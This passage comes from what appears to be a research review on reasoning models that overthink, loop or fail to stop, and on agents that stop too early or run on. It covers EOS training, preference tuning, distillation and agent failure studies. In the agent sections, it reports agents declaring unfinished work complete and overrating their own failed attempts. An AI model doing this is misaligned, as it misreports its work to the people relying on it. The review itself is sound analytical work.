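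| Accuracy with full reasoning | 55.8% | 58.3% | 64.4% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy if stopped at the first correct answer | 77.9% | 91.7% | 84.7% | 72.2% |
| Right at some point but wrong at the end | 22.1% | 33.3% | 20.3% | 33.3% |
| Average steps, full reasoning | 125.5 | 372.5 | 177.1 | 514.2 |
| Average steps to the first correct answer | 28.9 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 144.9 |

By these averages, between 72% and 92% of the steps came after the model could first have given the correct answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* reported a lower share, 41–52% of tokens, for other models and tasks.

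The third row adds no information to the fourth. A question counts as solved in the third row if the model was right at any cut, so the gain over full reasoning is by definition the rate of harmful overthinking. For Qwen3 on GPQA, 55.8% accuracy with full reasoning plus 22.1% harmful overthinking gives 77.9%.

The AIME columns are much less reliable than the GPQA figures because they probably rest on very few questions. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, but Qwen3's percentages are all multiples of one twelfth and InternS1's are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that the researchers counted as few as 12 and 18 questions. If so, 33.3% for Qwen3 means four questions out of 12, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

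Most of the experiments used vision-language models. Caldarella and colleagues tested five of them on six benchmarks. The share of questions with harmful overthinking ranged from 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on AI2D, a set of science diagrams, to 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of competition problems with pictures. On the easier benchmarks, reasoning hardly changed the scores. For example, ThinkLite-VL scored 75.7% on a general set of multiple-choice questions when it answered at once and 75.1% after reasoning.

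In one example, a model correctly answered that a picture showed 6 bricks, then decided that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to 5. In another, it correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

Another model sorted 4,842 such cases by type of error. Most involved misread images or faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any combination of model and benchmark. Rechecking arithmetic would therefore catch only a small part of the problem. However, the model sorting the cases had to choose from three categories, and calculation errors may be easier to confirm than faulty logic.

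### Lucky answers

A model that gives the correct answer when its reasoning is cut off early may be guessing. The method forces an answer after every step and counts the first correct one. This gives the model dozens of chances to be right, so one that is wavering between options could land on the correct answer without good grounds for choosing it.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, where a guess is less likely to be correct. They found the reverse, with rates of 0.11 for multiple-choice and 0.24 for free-form questions. This is good evidence that guessing doesn't explain all harmful overthinking, but it doesn't show how much guessing contributes to the multiple-choice results, because the two groups contain different questions and the free-form ones may be harder. Some free-form answers,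 such as a small number of bricks, are also easy to guess.

The wording of the interruption could also affect the result. Caldarella and colleagues varied the wording, the random seed and the model that extracted the answers, using one model and one benchmark. The ranking of questions by number of steps needed stayed nearly the same, though changing the wording altered it most.

A forced answer also differs from one the model reaches by itself. When forced to answer before writing any reasoning, Qwen3 got 37% of GPQA questions right. For those questions the method places the sufficient point at step zero, although the model hadn't yet stated an answer by itself and may have had little basis for the forced one.

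The researchers also tracked how long a correct answer lasted. The probability of still being right fell quickly after the first correct cut and settled at around 0.2 after roughly 100 further steps. This decline exaggerates the damage done by further reasoning. The average response had only about 17 steps, so those still running after 100 were unusual and probably came from questions the model was struggling with. Responses that were right and stopped early had already dropped out.

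### Correct only in hindsight

The model has no answer key, so checking a correct answer may have been sensible even if the check then went wrong.

Suppose a model's first answers are right on 60 of 100 questions. It keeps reasoning on all of them, corrects 20 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 8 of the 60 right ones, so it finishes with 72 right. The method would give a harmful overthinking rate of 8%, and an accuracy of 80% for stopping at the first correct answer. But a model that always stopped at its first answer would score 60%. To reach 80% without the answer key, it would have to know which answers needed more work.

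Caldarella and colleagues accept that nobody could use their ideal stopping point in practice. They also tested a rule that needs no answer key and stops the reasoning once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 |

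The stricter rule removed about half the steps and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while the looser one removed 70% and lowered it by 3.3 points. The reasoning that the rules cut off therefore corrected more answers than it spoiled, which supports the objection, at least for a crude rule. The small losses also show that most of the extra steps contributed little to accuracy.

The paper reports that these rules raised harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4% and 14.1%. These figures are hard to accept as they stand. By the paper's definition, accuracy plus harmful overthinking is the share of questions the model answered correctly at some point. Cutting a response short can't increase that share, yet it rises from 76.6% with no rule to 82.7% with the five-step rule. The rates may come from different samples or use different denominators.

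A comparison of two models doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that shorter reasoning leaves harmful overthinking unchanged. DualMind-VLM, which was trained to choose whether to reason at length, used 11.2 steps on average, while VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged reflection, used 23.4. Their accuracy was almost the same (66.3% and 66.6%), but DualMind-VLM had less harmful overthinking (8.6% compared with 11.1%). The models differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

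A better reply to the objection would be a signal, available while the model is still reasoning, that more work won't help. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *DyCon*. They asked models after each step to rate how difficult the rest of the problem was, and the ratings tended to fall as the reasoning went on. They also used 600 maths problems to fit a linear formula that predicts from a model's internal activations how much reasoning remains. When the prediction is low, DyCon makes the model less likely to produce words that begin another round of reflection.

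DyCon uses no answer key while the model is working. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it cut the average response on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 3,955 to 3,216 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 92.0%. Across six tests it removed 16% to 39% of the tokens, and accuracy didn't fall on any of them. Some reported accuracy gains are tiny. For example, the increase from 50.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2024 is one question out of 30.

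DyCon also discourages reflection before the model has an answer, so these savings don't measure the share of reasoning that follows the answer. They do show that the model didn't need a fair amount of its reasoning, and that it could have identified some of this as unnecessary without hindsight. At least in this model, not all of the extra checking was a reasonable response to doubt.

However, Tu and colleagues treat the amount of reasoning still to come as a measure of difficulty. A model that habitually rechecks easy answers has a lot of reasoning to come after each one, so the formula would rate those points as difficult and would not reduce the rechecking. Caldarella and colleagues reject length as a measure of difficulty for this reason. DyCon may therefore miss the most ingrained overthinking.

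In the same comparison, making the model answer without its usual reasoning lowered accuracy far more, from 92.0% to 80.0% on MATH-500 and from 50.0% to 16.7% on AIME 2024.

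## How the end-of-sequence token is learned

If ending the output doesn't change the reward, whether a model stops depends on what it learned elsewhere in training, and it may run on simply because it never learned to stop. A model learns when to produce the end-of-sequence (EOS) token from examples in which that token comes next. If those examples carry no training signal, or later training counteracts what they taught, the model can find the right answer and still fail to end its output.

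### A token the model reads but never learns to predict

Documents in pre-training data vary greatly in length, so developers usually join them end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal size, a practice called packing. An EOS token marks the boundary between documents. The loss at each position is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. Developers can mask the loss at chosen positions, so that the model receives the token there as input but is not trained to predict it.

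The Baidu model that began a web document after "So the answer is Yes." was trained with code that masked the loss on the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Li and colleagues found that the EOS tokens were in the right places in the training data and made up 0.1% of it, or about 200 million of 200 billion tokens. Because of the masking, the model received these tokens as input but was never trained to produce them.

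Masking probably trained the model to avoid the EOS token, rather than just leaving the token unlearned. Suppose the model gives EOS a probability of *p* at some position. Training raises the token's raw score in proportion to 1 − *p* if EOS comes next, and lowers it in proportion to *p* if another token does. With the mask, only the decreases remain. This would explain why the model began writing past correct answers, which it almost never did before the extra training.

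About 60% of the unwanted continuations began with the marker that opens a web document in Baidu's data. In training, such markers came just after an EOS token. The model had apparently learned that a new document follows a finished one, but not that it should produce EOS in between.

The table shows what changed when Li and colleagues restored the loss on EOS and kept everything else the same.

| Closed-answer questions in BBH | Loss on EOS masked | Loss on EOS restored |
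|---|---|---|
| Extracted answer begins with the correct one | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Of these, accepted by the scorer | 37.34% | 99.69% |
| Of these, followed by further text | 62.66% | 0.31% |

The model found the right answer equally often in both runs, so the change affected only how it ended its output. Packing did not cause the difference, because both runs used the same packed data. Scores on eleven of the 15 other benchmarks changed by less than one point, so a developer who looked only at those eleven would have missed the fault. The largest change among the 15 was on HumanEval, a set of coding tasks, where the score rose from 32.32 to 42.07.

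This is strong evidence about the cause, because the two runs differed in only one setting, but it doesn't show how often other developers make the same mistake.

### Decoding that need not end

A model that gives EOS a reasonable probability may still never produce it, depending on how the surrounding program chooses tokens. Let eₜ be the probability of EOS at step t, given that the output has not already ended. If the program samples from the model's full distribution, the probability that the output is still running after T steps is

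(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_T).

If eₜ, the probability of EOS at step t, never falls below 0.001, the probability that the output is still going shrinks towards zero, so the output is certain to end eventually. The chance that it passes 5,000 tokens is at most 0.7%. But if eₜ falls quickly enough as the output grows, the probability that the output is still going levels off above zero. With eₜ = 1/(t + 1)², it levels off at one half, so half of all outputs would never end even though EOS is possible at every step.

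Most programs don't sample from the full distribution. Greedy decoding, for example, always takes the most probable token. Suppose that at every possible stopping point a model gives EOS a 40% probability and "Wait" a 41% probability. Full sampling would probably end the output within a few such points, but greedy decoding would never end it.

Other rules discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.8, a token with a probability of 85% is the only one kept, so an EOS token with the remaining 15% can't be selected. If the rule prevents EOS from being selected at every step, only a hard limit ends the run. A run can therefore reach the limit even if the model had some tendency to stop.

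### Preference training and the end of a reply

Later training can weaken an ending that a model has already learned. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, it increases

log (π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log (π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)),

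where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the reference model. The comparisons still serve as a reward proxy, because DPO treats β times each logarithm as the reward that the response implies. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, normally including the EOS token at the end. DPO therefore tends to make ending more likely after the preferred response and less likely after the rejected one.

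*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in models designed to practise conversation with autistic children. These models tend to go along with a child's mistakes, such as a claim that apples are blue. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train three models to reproduce example replies from a collection of clinical dialogues. They then applied DPO to 912 pairs of replies, each with one reply that gave in to the child and one that didn't. For the model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of test replies that didn't give in rose from 58% to 87%, but the replies also became longer and more repetitive.

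| Training | Average tokens | Replies of 30 tokens or more | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.54 | 2.20% | 0.98% |
| followed by DPO | 17.76 | 10.44% | 4.13% |
| followed by SimPO | 7.94 | 1.10% | 0.36% |
| followed by TD-DPO | 7.75 | 0.55% | 0.33% |

To see whether the model had become less likely to stop, the researchers gave it a dialogue and a complete reference reply, then measured the probability of EOS as the next token. The probability was lower after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone. It was still lower when they let the models write up to 16 more tokens.

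A lower probability of EOS at that point isn't necessarily a fault, since the extra text may be useful. The preferred replies in the training data averaged 16.26 characters and the rejected ones 12.78, so DPO may have taught the model to favour longer replies, as happens with many reward models. But a preference for length doesn't easily explain why repetition quadrupled.

SimPO, a related method, learned from the same pairs but produced shorter replies than supervised fine-tuning. The preference data alone therefore didn't make the replies longer. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so a response gains nothing merely from having more tokens. This could instead teach the model to cut its replies short, but there was little sign of that on a separate test of ordinary clinical dialogue. SimPO's replies there were about one token shorter than those from supervised fine-tuning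 and resembled the reference replies almost as closely.

TD-DPO, the paper's own method, doubles the weight of tokens in the rejected reply that differ from the preferred reply and halves the weight of those that both replies share. When Lai and colleagues applied the same weights only to the preferred reply, the average length was 17.16 tokens, almost as long as with ordinary DPO. This suggests that the damage comes from lowering the probability of the rejected reply. Both replies have to end, so EOS is presumably among the shared tokens, and making it less likely after one reply could make it less likely after similar ones. The researchers found that DPO disturbed shared tokens more than TD-DPO did, but they didn't test EOS's contribution separately.

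Here a reward proxy probably contributed to over-generation because the update seems to have suppressed a token unrelated to the preference, not because the proxy gave higher scores to text after the end. The detailed measurements come from one model and very short Chinese replies, so the effect may be weaker when paired responses share less text.

### A student that stops too early and too late

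In distillation, a student model learns to match the predictions of a teacher model. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) uses the same model in both roles. The student receives a problem and writes a solution. The teacher is a frozen copy that also receives a reference solution and predicts the next token at every point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, with no reward for a correct answer.

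Models trained this way can stop too early on some problems and too late on others. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. To look for early stopping, the researchers gave 500 problems to the 1.7-billion-parameter student. It failed on 236, and the teacher solved 210 of those. In 93 of the 210, the student's response was shorter than the teacher's. The researchers removed the EOS token from these 93 responses and let the teacher continue them. The teacher wrote more in 51 cases and reached the right answer in 34 of them.

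The 34 repaired responses are 37% of the 93 short failures but only 14% of all 236 failures. The teacher had the reference solution, so the test shows that the student's text could lead to a right answer, not that the student would have found it. In the 42 cases where the teacher did not continue, it stopped at the same point as the student despite having the solution, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly would still stop too early.

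Responses that ran to the length limit were mostly repetition. In one, the model wrote the same equation 126 times and used 32,597 tokens without giving a correct answer.

The gap between teacher and student on the stop tokens also grew during training. By the end, the teacher's log-probability for them was higher than the student's by 9.59 on average, a ratio of about 15,000. This ratio overstates the effect on the output, because the average covers every position in the text, and at most of them neither model would stop. If the probability of stopping in mid-sentence falls from one in 100 million to one in 1.5 trillion, the output doesn't change. The student's lower probabilities for the stop tokens fit running on better than stopping early.

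### Training the choice to stop or continue

Ordinary distillation treats the stop tokens as a few entries among many thousands. The remedy that He and colleagues propose, TA-OPSD, adds a loss for the choice between stopping and continuing. Let p be the total probability that the student gives to the stop tokens at some position, and q the teacher's total. The loss there is

q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

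This is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, and it is zero when p equals q. If the student would stop with probability 0.6 and the teacher with probability 0.1, the loss is about 0.55 and training makes the student less likely to stop. If the probabilities are swapped, the loss is about 0.75 and training makes the student more likely to stop. In mid-sentence, where both probabilities are tiny, the loss is close to zero even if their ratio is huge, so the loss mainly affects training at points where at least one of the models has a real chance of stopping.

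TA-OPSD also trains the model against repetition. Before the main training, the researchers collected responses from the original model and searched them for passages that appeared at least three times. They took part of the third occurrence, along with all the text that led up to it. For each token in the repeated part, the extra loss is

−log(1 − p(token)).

A token adds 4.6 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 99%, but only 0.01 if the probability is 1%. The student processes the earlier text first, so the loss penalises the passage only where it repeats that text. The loss doesn't apply to stop tokens, so it never directly discourages stopping, but it trains the student only to avoid repeating itself, not to stop.

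The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on three sets of competition maths problems, with 12 responses to each problem.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD | 22.99% | 7.55% |
| OPSD with the stop/continue loss | 26.34% | 6.46% |
| OPSD with the repetition loss | 23.66% | 2.92% |
| TA-OPSD (both losses) | 27.82% | 4.77% |

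Most of the gain in accuracy came from the stop/continue loss. The repetition loss kept more responses from reaching the limit but hardly raised accuracy, probably because a model that breaks out of a loop still has to solve the problem. The two losses also conflict somewhat, since adding the stop/continue loss to the repetition loss raised the share of responses that reached the limit from 2.92% to 4.77%.

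Premature termination also became rarer. On AIME 2024, the researchers counted wrong responses that ended within 1,024 tokens without repetition, on problems the teacher could solve. The number fell from 46 of 360 under OPSD to 11 of 360 under TA-OPSD. Average length across the three tests fell only from 5,219 to 5,198 tokens, because responses that had stopped early tended to get longer and those that had reached the limit tended to get shorter.

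The gains were smaller in larger models. Accuracy rose from 35.88% to 39.61% with 4 billion parameters and from 52.55% to 53.87% with 8 billion. The tests contain only 100 problems, so the gain with 8 billion may not mean much. OPSD had reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.11% to 35.88%, so part of that model's gain only recovered this loss.

### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied repetition in openly available reasoning models. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 words or tokens, appeared at least 20 times. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities.

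Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. On AIME problems at temperature 0, the student model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model that wrote its training examples, hardly looped at all. If the student had learned the teacher's behaviour exactly, it would have looped just as rarely, so the loops must come largely from errors in what the student learned.

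On a problem about sorting pairs of letters, the student kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its response at the start of the final loop and had each model continue it five times at temperature 0. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check whether each contained any of the ideas needed for a solution. One of the student's did, compared with 34 of the teacher's.

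### An easy step back and a hard step forward

Pipis and colleagues explain the difference partly by what they call risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the next logical step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The student learns to restate easily, but can't distinguish the right next step from n − 1 others that are right in other proofs. It fits the training data best by giving each of the n steps a probability of 0.7/n and restating a probability of 0.3. With n = 5, each step gets 0.14, so at temperature 0 the student always restates, whereas the teacher would always take the next step. If restating brings the student back to the same choice, it loops.

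To test this, they trained small models on a maze-like puzzle. A single edge leads from the start to a junction, where five paths each lead to a dead end, one of which is the goal. The model reads a list of all the edges and must write a route from start to goal. At each point in the training routes, the route moves forward with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard, because the model has to work out which path leads to the goal. Earlier research had found that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn how to make this choice.

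At temperature 0, the trained models went back and forth between the start and the junction, as the argument predicts. Eventually they picked a path more or less at random, so they reached the goal about one time in five. Shortening the paths made the choice at the junction easier to learn, and the looping nearly disappeared.

In another version, the training examples sometimes explored wrong paths before finding the right one. At temperature 0, models trained on these examples often went back and forth between the start and the junction, then ended the output before reaching the goal. Their accuracy was close to zero.

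### Errors that repeat themselves

Loops can appear even when no step is hard to learn. In a second experiment, the training route followed one of the five paths at random on each visit to the junction, and returned to the start after a wrong one. A perfect model would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were off by only around five percentage points, but its most probable path was the same as before on 96.7% of consecutive visits, compared with about 20% if the errors were independent. At temperature 0, a small but persistent preference is enough to send the model down the same wrong path repeatedly.

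The researchers then changed the training examples to make visited paths slightly less likely. When they lowered the probability of each visited path by ten percentage points, the most probable path stayed the same on 61.6% of consecutive visits. A perfect learner would have scored 0%, because a visited path was never the most probable choice in those examples. Even so, the change made accuracy nearly perfect at every temperature.

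Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. In real reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues found that the next token became more predictable as a loop went on. As the repeated text takes up more of the probability, less remains for other tokens, including EOS. The probability of stopping could then shrink so fast that the output might never end, even under full sampling.

### What temperature can fix

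In the maze with exploration, the model assigned a probability of about 0.35 to returning to the start and about 0.13 to each of the five paths. At temperature 0, it always returns. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the model returns 59% of the time and takes each path 8% of the time. At temperature 1, it returns 35% of the time.

A higher temperature therefore breaks the loop, but the model still takes the right path on only about 13% of its visits to the junction, compared with 50% in the training examples. At temperature 1 its responses averaged 105.5 steps, while a perfect learner would need 24.8. The gap was smaller when the errors were small, as in the experiment with equally likely paths, where the averages were 44.7 and 27.7 steps. The student models also wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperature, even when they no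 longer looped. Because the model can still take a long time to find the right path, raising the temperature helps only if the output limit is long enough.

### Loops after reinforcement learning

The maze models looped after training only to predict the next token, so loops don't require a reward. There is little direct evidence on whether reward makes them more common. Pipis and colleagues compared Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft trained by distillation, with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which also received a small amount of reinforcement learning afterwards. The two looped about equally often. This suggests that light reinforcement learning has little effect on looping, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

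They also argue, though they didn't test it, that reinforcement learning could produce loops in the same way as distillation. A model that samples several responses and learns from the correct ones is, in effect, learning from a better version of itself. If it can't fully learn the hard steps in those responses, it may fall back on the easy ones.

A reward for correct answers should discourage loops that never reach an answer, since they get no reward. But GRPO divides the penalty by the response's length, so each token of a long loop is penalised very little.

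## Agents that act past completion or stop before it

An agent can fail at the end of a task in more ways than a model that writes a single response. It can repeat commands as well as sentences, declare unfinished work complete, or finish the work and then keep changing things. Several studies count these failures, but most only describe how existing agents behave, and hardly any compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

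### Categories of failure

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) sort failed runs into categories adapted from Merrill and colleagues' work on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Five of the categories concern how a run ends or should have ended.

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Unaware of termination | Keeps acting beyond a reasonable stopping point, after it has succeeded or after success has clearly become impossible |
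| Step repetition | Repeats a step in the same way although nothing relevant has changed |
| Premature termination | Declares the task complete before meeting its stated objectives or supplying required checks or information |
| No or irrelevant verification | Declares completion without checking the result, or after checking something that doesn't matter |
| Weak verification | Checks the result but misses properties it needs in order to be correct |

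Suppose an agent has to repair a web server so that a test page loads. If it restarts the server four times with the same broken settings, it is repeating steps. If it edits the settings and declares success without loading the page, it has skipped verification, and if the page is still broken, it has also terminated prematurely. If the page loads and the agent then starts rewriting the server's logging rules, it is unaware of termination. One run can fall into several categories, so the category rates needn't add up to 100%.

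Definitions also differ between studies, so rates of "termination miss" and "unaware of termination" aren't interchangeable. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the first term only for steps taken after the task is complete, whereas the second also covers an agent that keeps trying when it has no chance of success.

Some agents keep running because of the program around them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes endless loops in which an agent's output keeps triggering further model or tool calls, and no turn cap, timeout or budget covers that path. The model may contribute by retrying, but a working limit would have ended the loop anyway.

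### How often agents fail in these ways

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents share a task. Their taxonomy, MAST, is now commonly used to label agent failures. Across 1,642 recorded runs, step repetition accounted for 15.7%, failure to recognise that the task was complete for 12.4%, and premature termination for 6.2%. These figures appear to be shares of all the failures found, not shares of runs. The systems used models that are now old, and earlier versions of the paper gave different rates.

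Repeating a step isn't always a fault. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to agents that carry out investigations, and found step repetition in both successful and failed runs, at rates of 71% and 59% respectively for Gemini-3-Flash. An agent may reasonably look at the same log twice while it explores, so a count of repeated steps will overstate how often agents get stuck.

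Suvarna and colleagues compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, a much larger model that is among the best with openly available weights. They took failed runs from a set of 100 command-line tasks and had GPT-5 judge whether each run matched each category of failure. Repeating steps, weak verification and disobeying the task's instructions were among the most common failures for all three models, and the small models showed them more often. But unawareness of termination was about as common in the small models as in the large one.

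The large model, GLM-5.2, failed about 27% of its attempts and Tmax-9B about 45%, so if both ran on in the same share of failed runs, GLM-5.2 ran on less often overall. If one failed run in ten showed unawareness of termination, for example, that would be about 2.7% of all attempts for GLM-5.2 and 4.5% for Tmax-9B. The result still suggests that greater capability reduces repetition and poor checking more than it reduces running on, though with only one large model the evidence is thin.

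The study also leaves out most over-generation in the strict sense, because the judge assessed only failed runs. An agent that repaired the server, spent 20 more turns on pointless checks and left the page working would count as a success. Its run would be included only if the extra work broke something or the task failed for another reason. Published failure rates are therefore a poor measure of how much work agents do after they have succeeded.

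Labels from an AI judge are another weak point. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 diagnosed recorded failures correctly only 18.15% of the time when they gave it the logs directly. The judge in *Blind Spots* had an easier task, since it considered one defined category at a time and didn't have to find the step that caused the failure. Still, distinguishing a sensible extra check from a pointless one takes judgement, and a single AI judge could make the same mistake for every model. Bi and colleagues' dataset can't supply better rates, because they made it by inserting faults into successful runs.

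### Recognising finished work

An agent has to assess its work accurately to stop at the right moment. Suvarna and colleagues tested a similar ability. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of the 100 tasks 32 times, then asked each model to pick the attempt most likely to have passed. The models read the commands and outputs but couldn't run anything.

| Who picks the attempt | Share of picks that passed |
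|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% |

Even GLM-5.2 closed only about half of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. On one task from the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had passed. An agent that judges its own work this poorly will often stop too early, fully confident that it has finished, and telling it to check its work first may not help much.

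All three models also overestimated their chances of success before they began. On the 100 tasks, GLM-5.2's average prediction was 13 percentage points above its true success rate, compared with 22 points for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. Neither test measures the decision to stop during a run, when an agent can still try the result and, if it runs a good check, needs less judgement than an agent that only reads a log.

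### Loops and turn limits in Endless Terminals

In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on 3,255 automatically generated command-line tasks. In each turn, the agent wrote reasoning and one command, then read the output. A run ended when the agent issued a "done" command or reached a limit of 16 turns or 16,000 tokens. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the files and gave a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps.

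On unseen tasks of the same kind, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 10.7% to 53.3%, and a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on 15,000 runs by a stronger model improved from 42.6% to 59.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder benchmark written by people, the Qwen3-8B agent improved only from 1.1% to 6.7%. It solved 12 of the 89 tasks at least once in five attempts at each.

Gandhi and colleagues classified the other 77 tasks and reported loops in 39%, exhausted turn limits in 26% and early endings with a wrong solution in 49%. The percentages add up to 114 because 11 tasks showed both a loop and an exhausted limit.

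| Unsolved tasks | Number |
|---|---|
| Loop, without exhausting the turns | 19 |
| Turns exhausted, without a loop | 9 |
| Both | 11 |
| Ended early with a wrong solution | 38 |
| Total | 77 |

The trained agent stopped too early on about half of the tasks it never solved, and looped or ran out of turns on the other half. The early stops were often in specialised fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics, where the agent lacked the knowledge to solve the task and probably also to notice that its solution was wrong.

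The researchers measured what share of the commands an agent issued after its first error were unique. This share averaged 0.49 in successful tasks and 0.18 in failed tasks with loops. At that average, a looping agent that issued 50 commands after an error used about nine different ones. Successful agents also repeated themselves about half the time, which again suggests that some repetition is normal.

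The test conditions may have made loops more likely. The agent had 16 turns in training but 64 in the evaluation, so it had never practised beyond the 16th. When its context filled up, the program condensed the history into a list of earlier commands. If the agent could no longer see what those commands had returned, it had less reason to avoid repeating them.

### Long tasks and early stopping

*SkillHorizon* (2026) builds long office tasks by joining shorter ones, and limits the agent's tool calls. When the nominal length grew from 64,000 tokens to a million, the share of whole tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed fell from 78.6% to 8.1%. It rarely failed because it ran out of tool calls. When it gave a wrong final answer, it had typically left 18.1% of its allowed calls unused on the shortest tasks and 96.1% on the longest. In 83.0% of the wrong answers measured at the greatest length,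 it had met less than a quarter of the task's intermediate goals and still had more than half of its calls left.

In another case, a GPT model had to produce 81 pages and stopped after 11. It had used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls, or about 16 per page. At that rate, all 81 pages would have taken about 1,270 calls, well within the limit. The program also hadn't yet shortened the model's context, so the early stop wasn't caused by missing history.

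The program used to run an agent can make a large difference to such failures. *SkillHorizon* tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 finance tasks in two such programs. In a general-purpose testing program, the model succeeded on 18% of the tasks and gave a wrong final answer on 38. In Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents, it succeeded on 84% and gave a wrong final answer on eight. The researchers had switched off Codex's command line, web access and use of multiple agents, so those features don't explain the improvement.

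The comparison doesn't show which difference between the programs mattered. It could be the instructions, the way Codex returns tool results, or how it handles a message with no tool call. But the same model gave far fewer wrong final answers in one program than in the other, so a high rate of early stopping in one setup is poor evidence that training taught the model to stop early.

### Reporting the stage of a task

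The agent that called done() at 27.5 Mbps came from Wang and colleagues' study of whether agents can tell how far a task has progressed. They used the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, which meant that it was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but hadn't finished, or had nothing left to do.

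To determine the right tag for each message, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read the resulting state before looking at the model's tag. The state can't show whether an agent that hasn't acted yet is gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag at that stage.

Of the 11 models that completed the full set, four hardly ever added a tag, while the other seven added one at least 93.2% of the time when it was due. The table gives the share of correct tags for four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

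| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, a format for structured data, so the strict scorer rejected every tag. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same with about a third of its replies. The figures for these two models come from a second scoring, in which the researchers removed the wrapper but kept the same rules for the tag.

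The older models mostly went wrong in the middle of a task, usually by naming a stage they had already left. A program that relied on those tags would have correctly let the agent continue. But among the five models that did worst mid-task, between 10% and 18% of the wrong but well-formed tags marked the task as complete, which could have ended a run early.

GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error. It tagged 135 messages after the environment showed that the task was complete, and got 65 right. The other 70 tags named an earlier stage, so a program that relied on them would have kept going unnecessarily. These errors might suggest that the model can't recognise completion.

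Most of the errors occurred in two situations. In 18 cases, GPT-6 Astra had correctly handed the customer over to a human, and in another 42, the fault was fixed but the customer hadn't yet confirmed it. The agent tagged none of these 60 cases as complete. It got 65 of the other 75 cases right, or 87%. It seems to have treated "complete" as meaning that the customer's problem was solved and the customer had said so.

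This reading is sensible for a customer-service agent. An agent that waits for the customer to try the connection may discover a remaining fault, and one that has transferred a customer may not regard the problem as solved. The 48.1% is therefore better evidence that two definitions of completion differ than that agents can't detect completion. The researchers found confirmations by searching for words such as "fixed" and "thanks", which is a rough method. They also don't claim that caution caused the errors.

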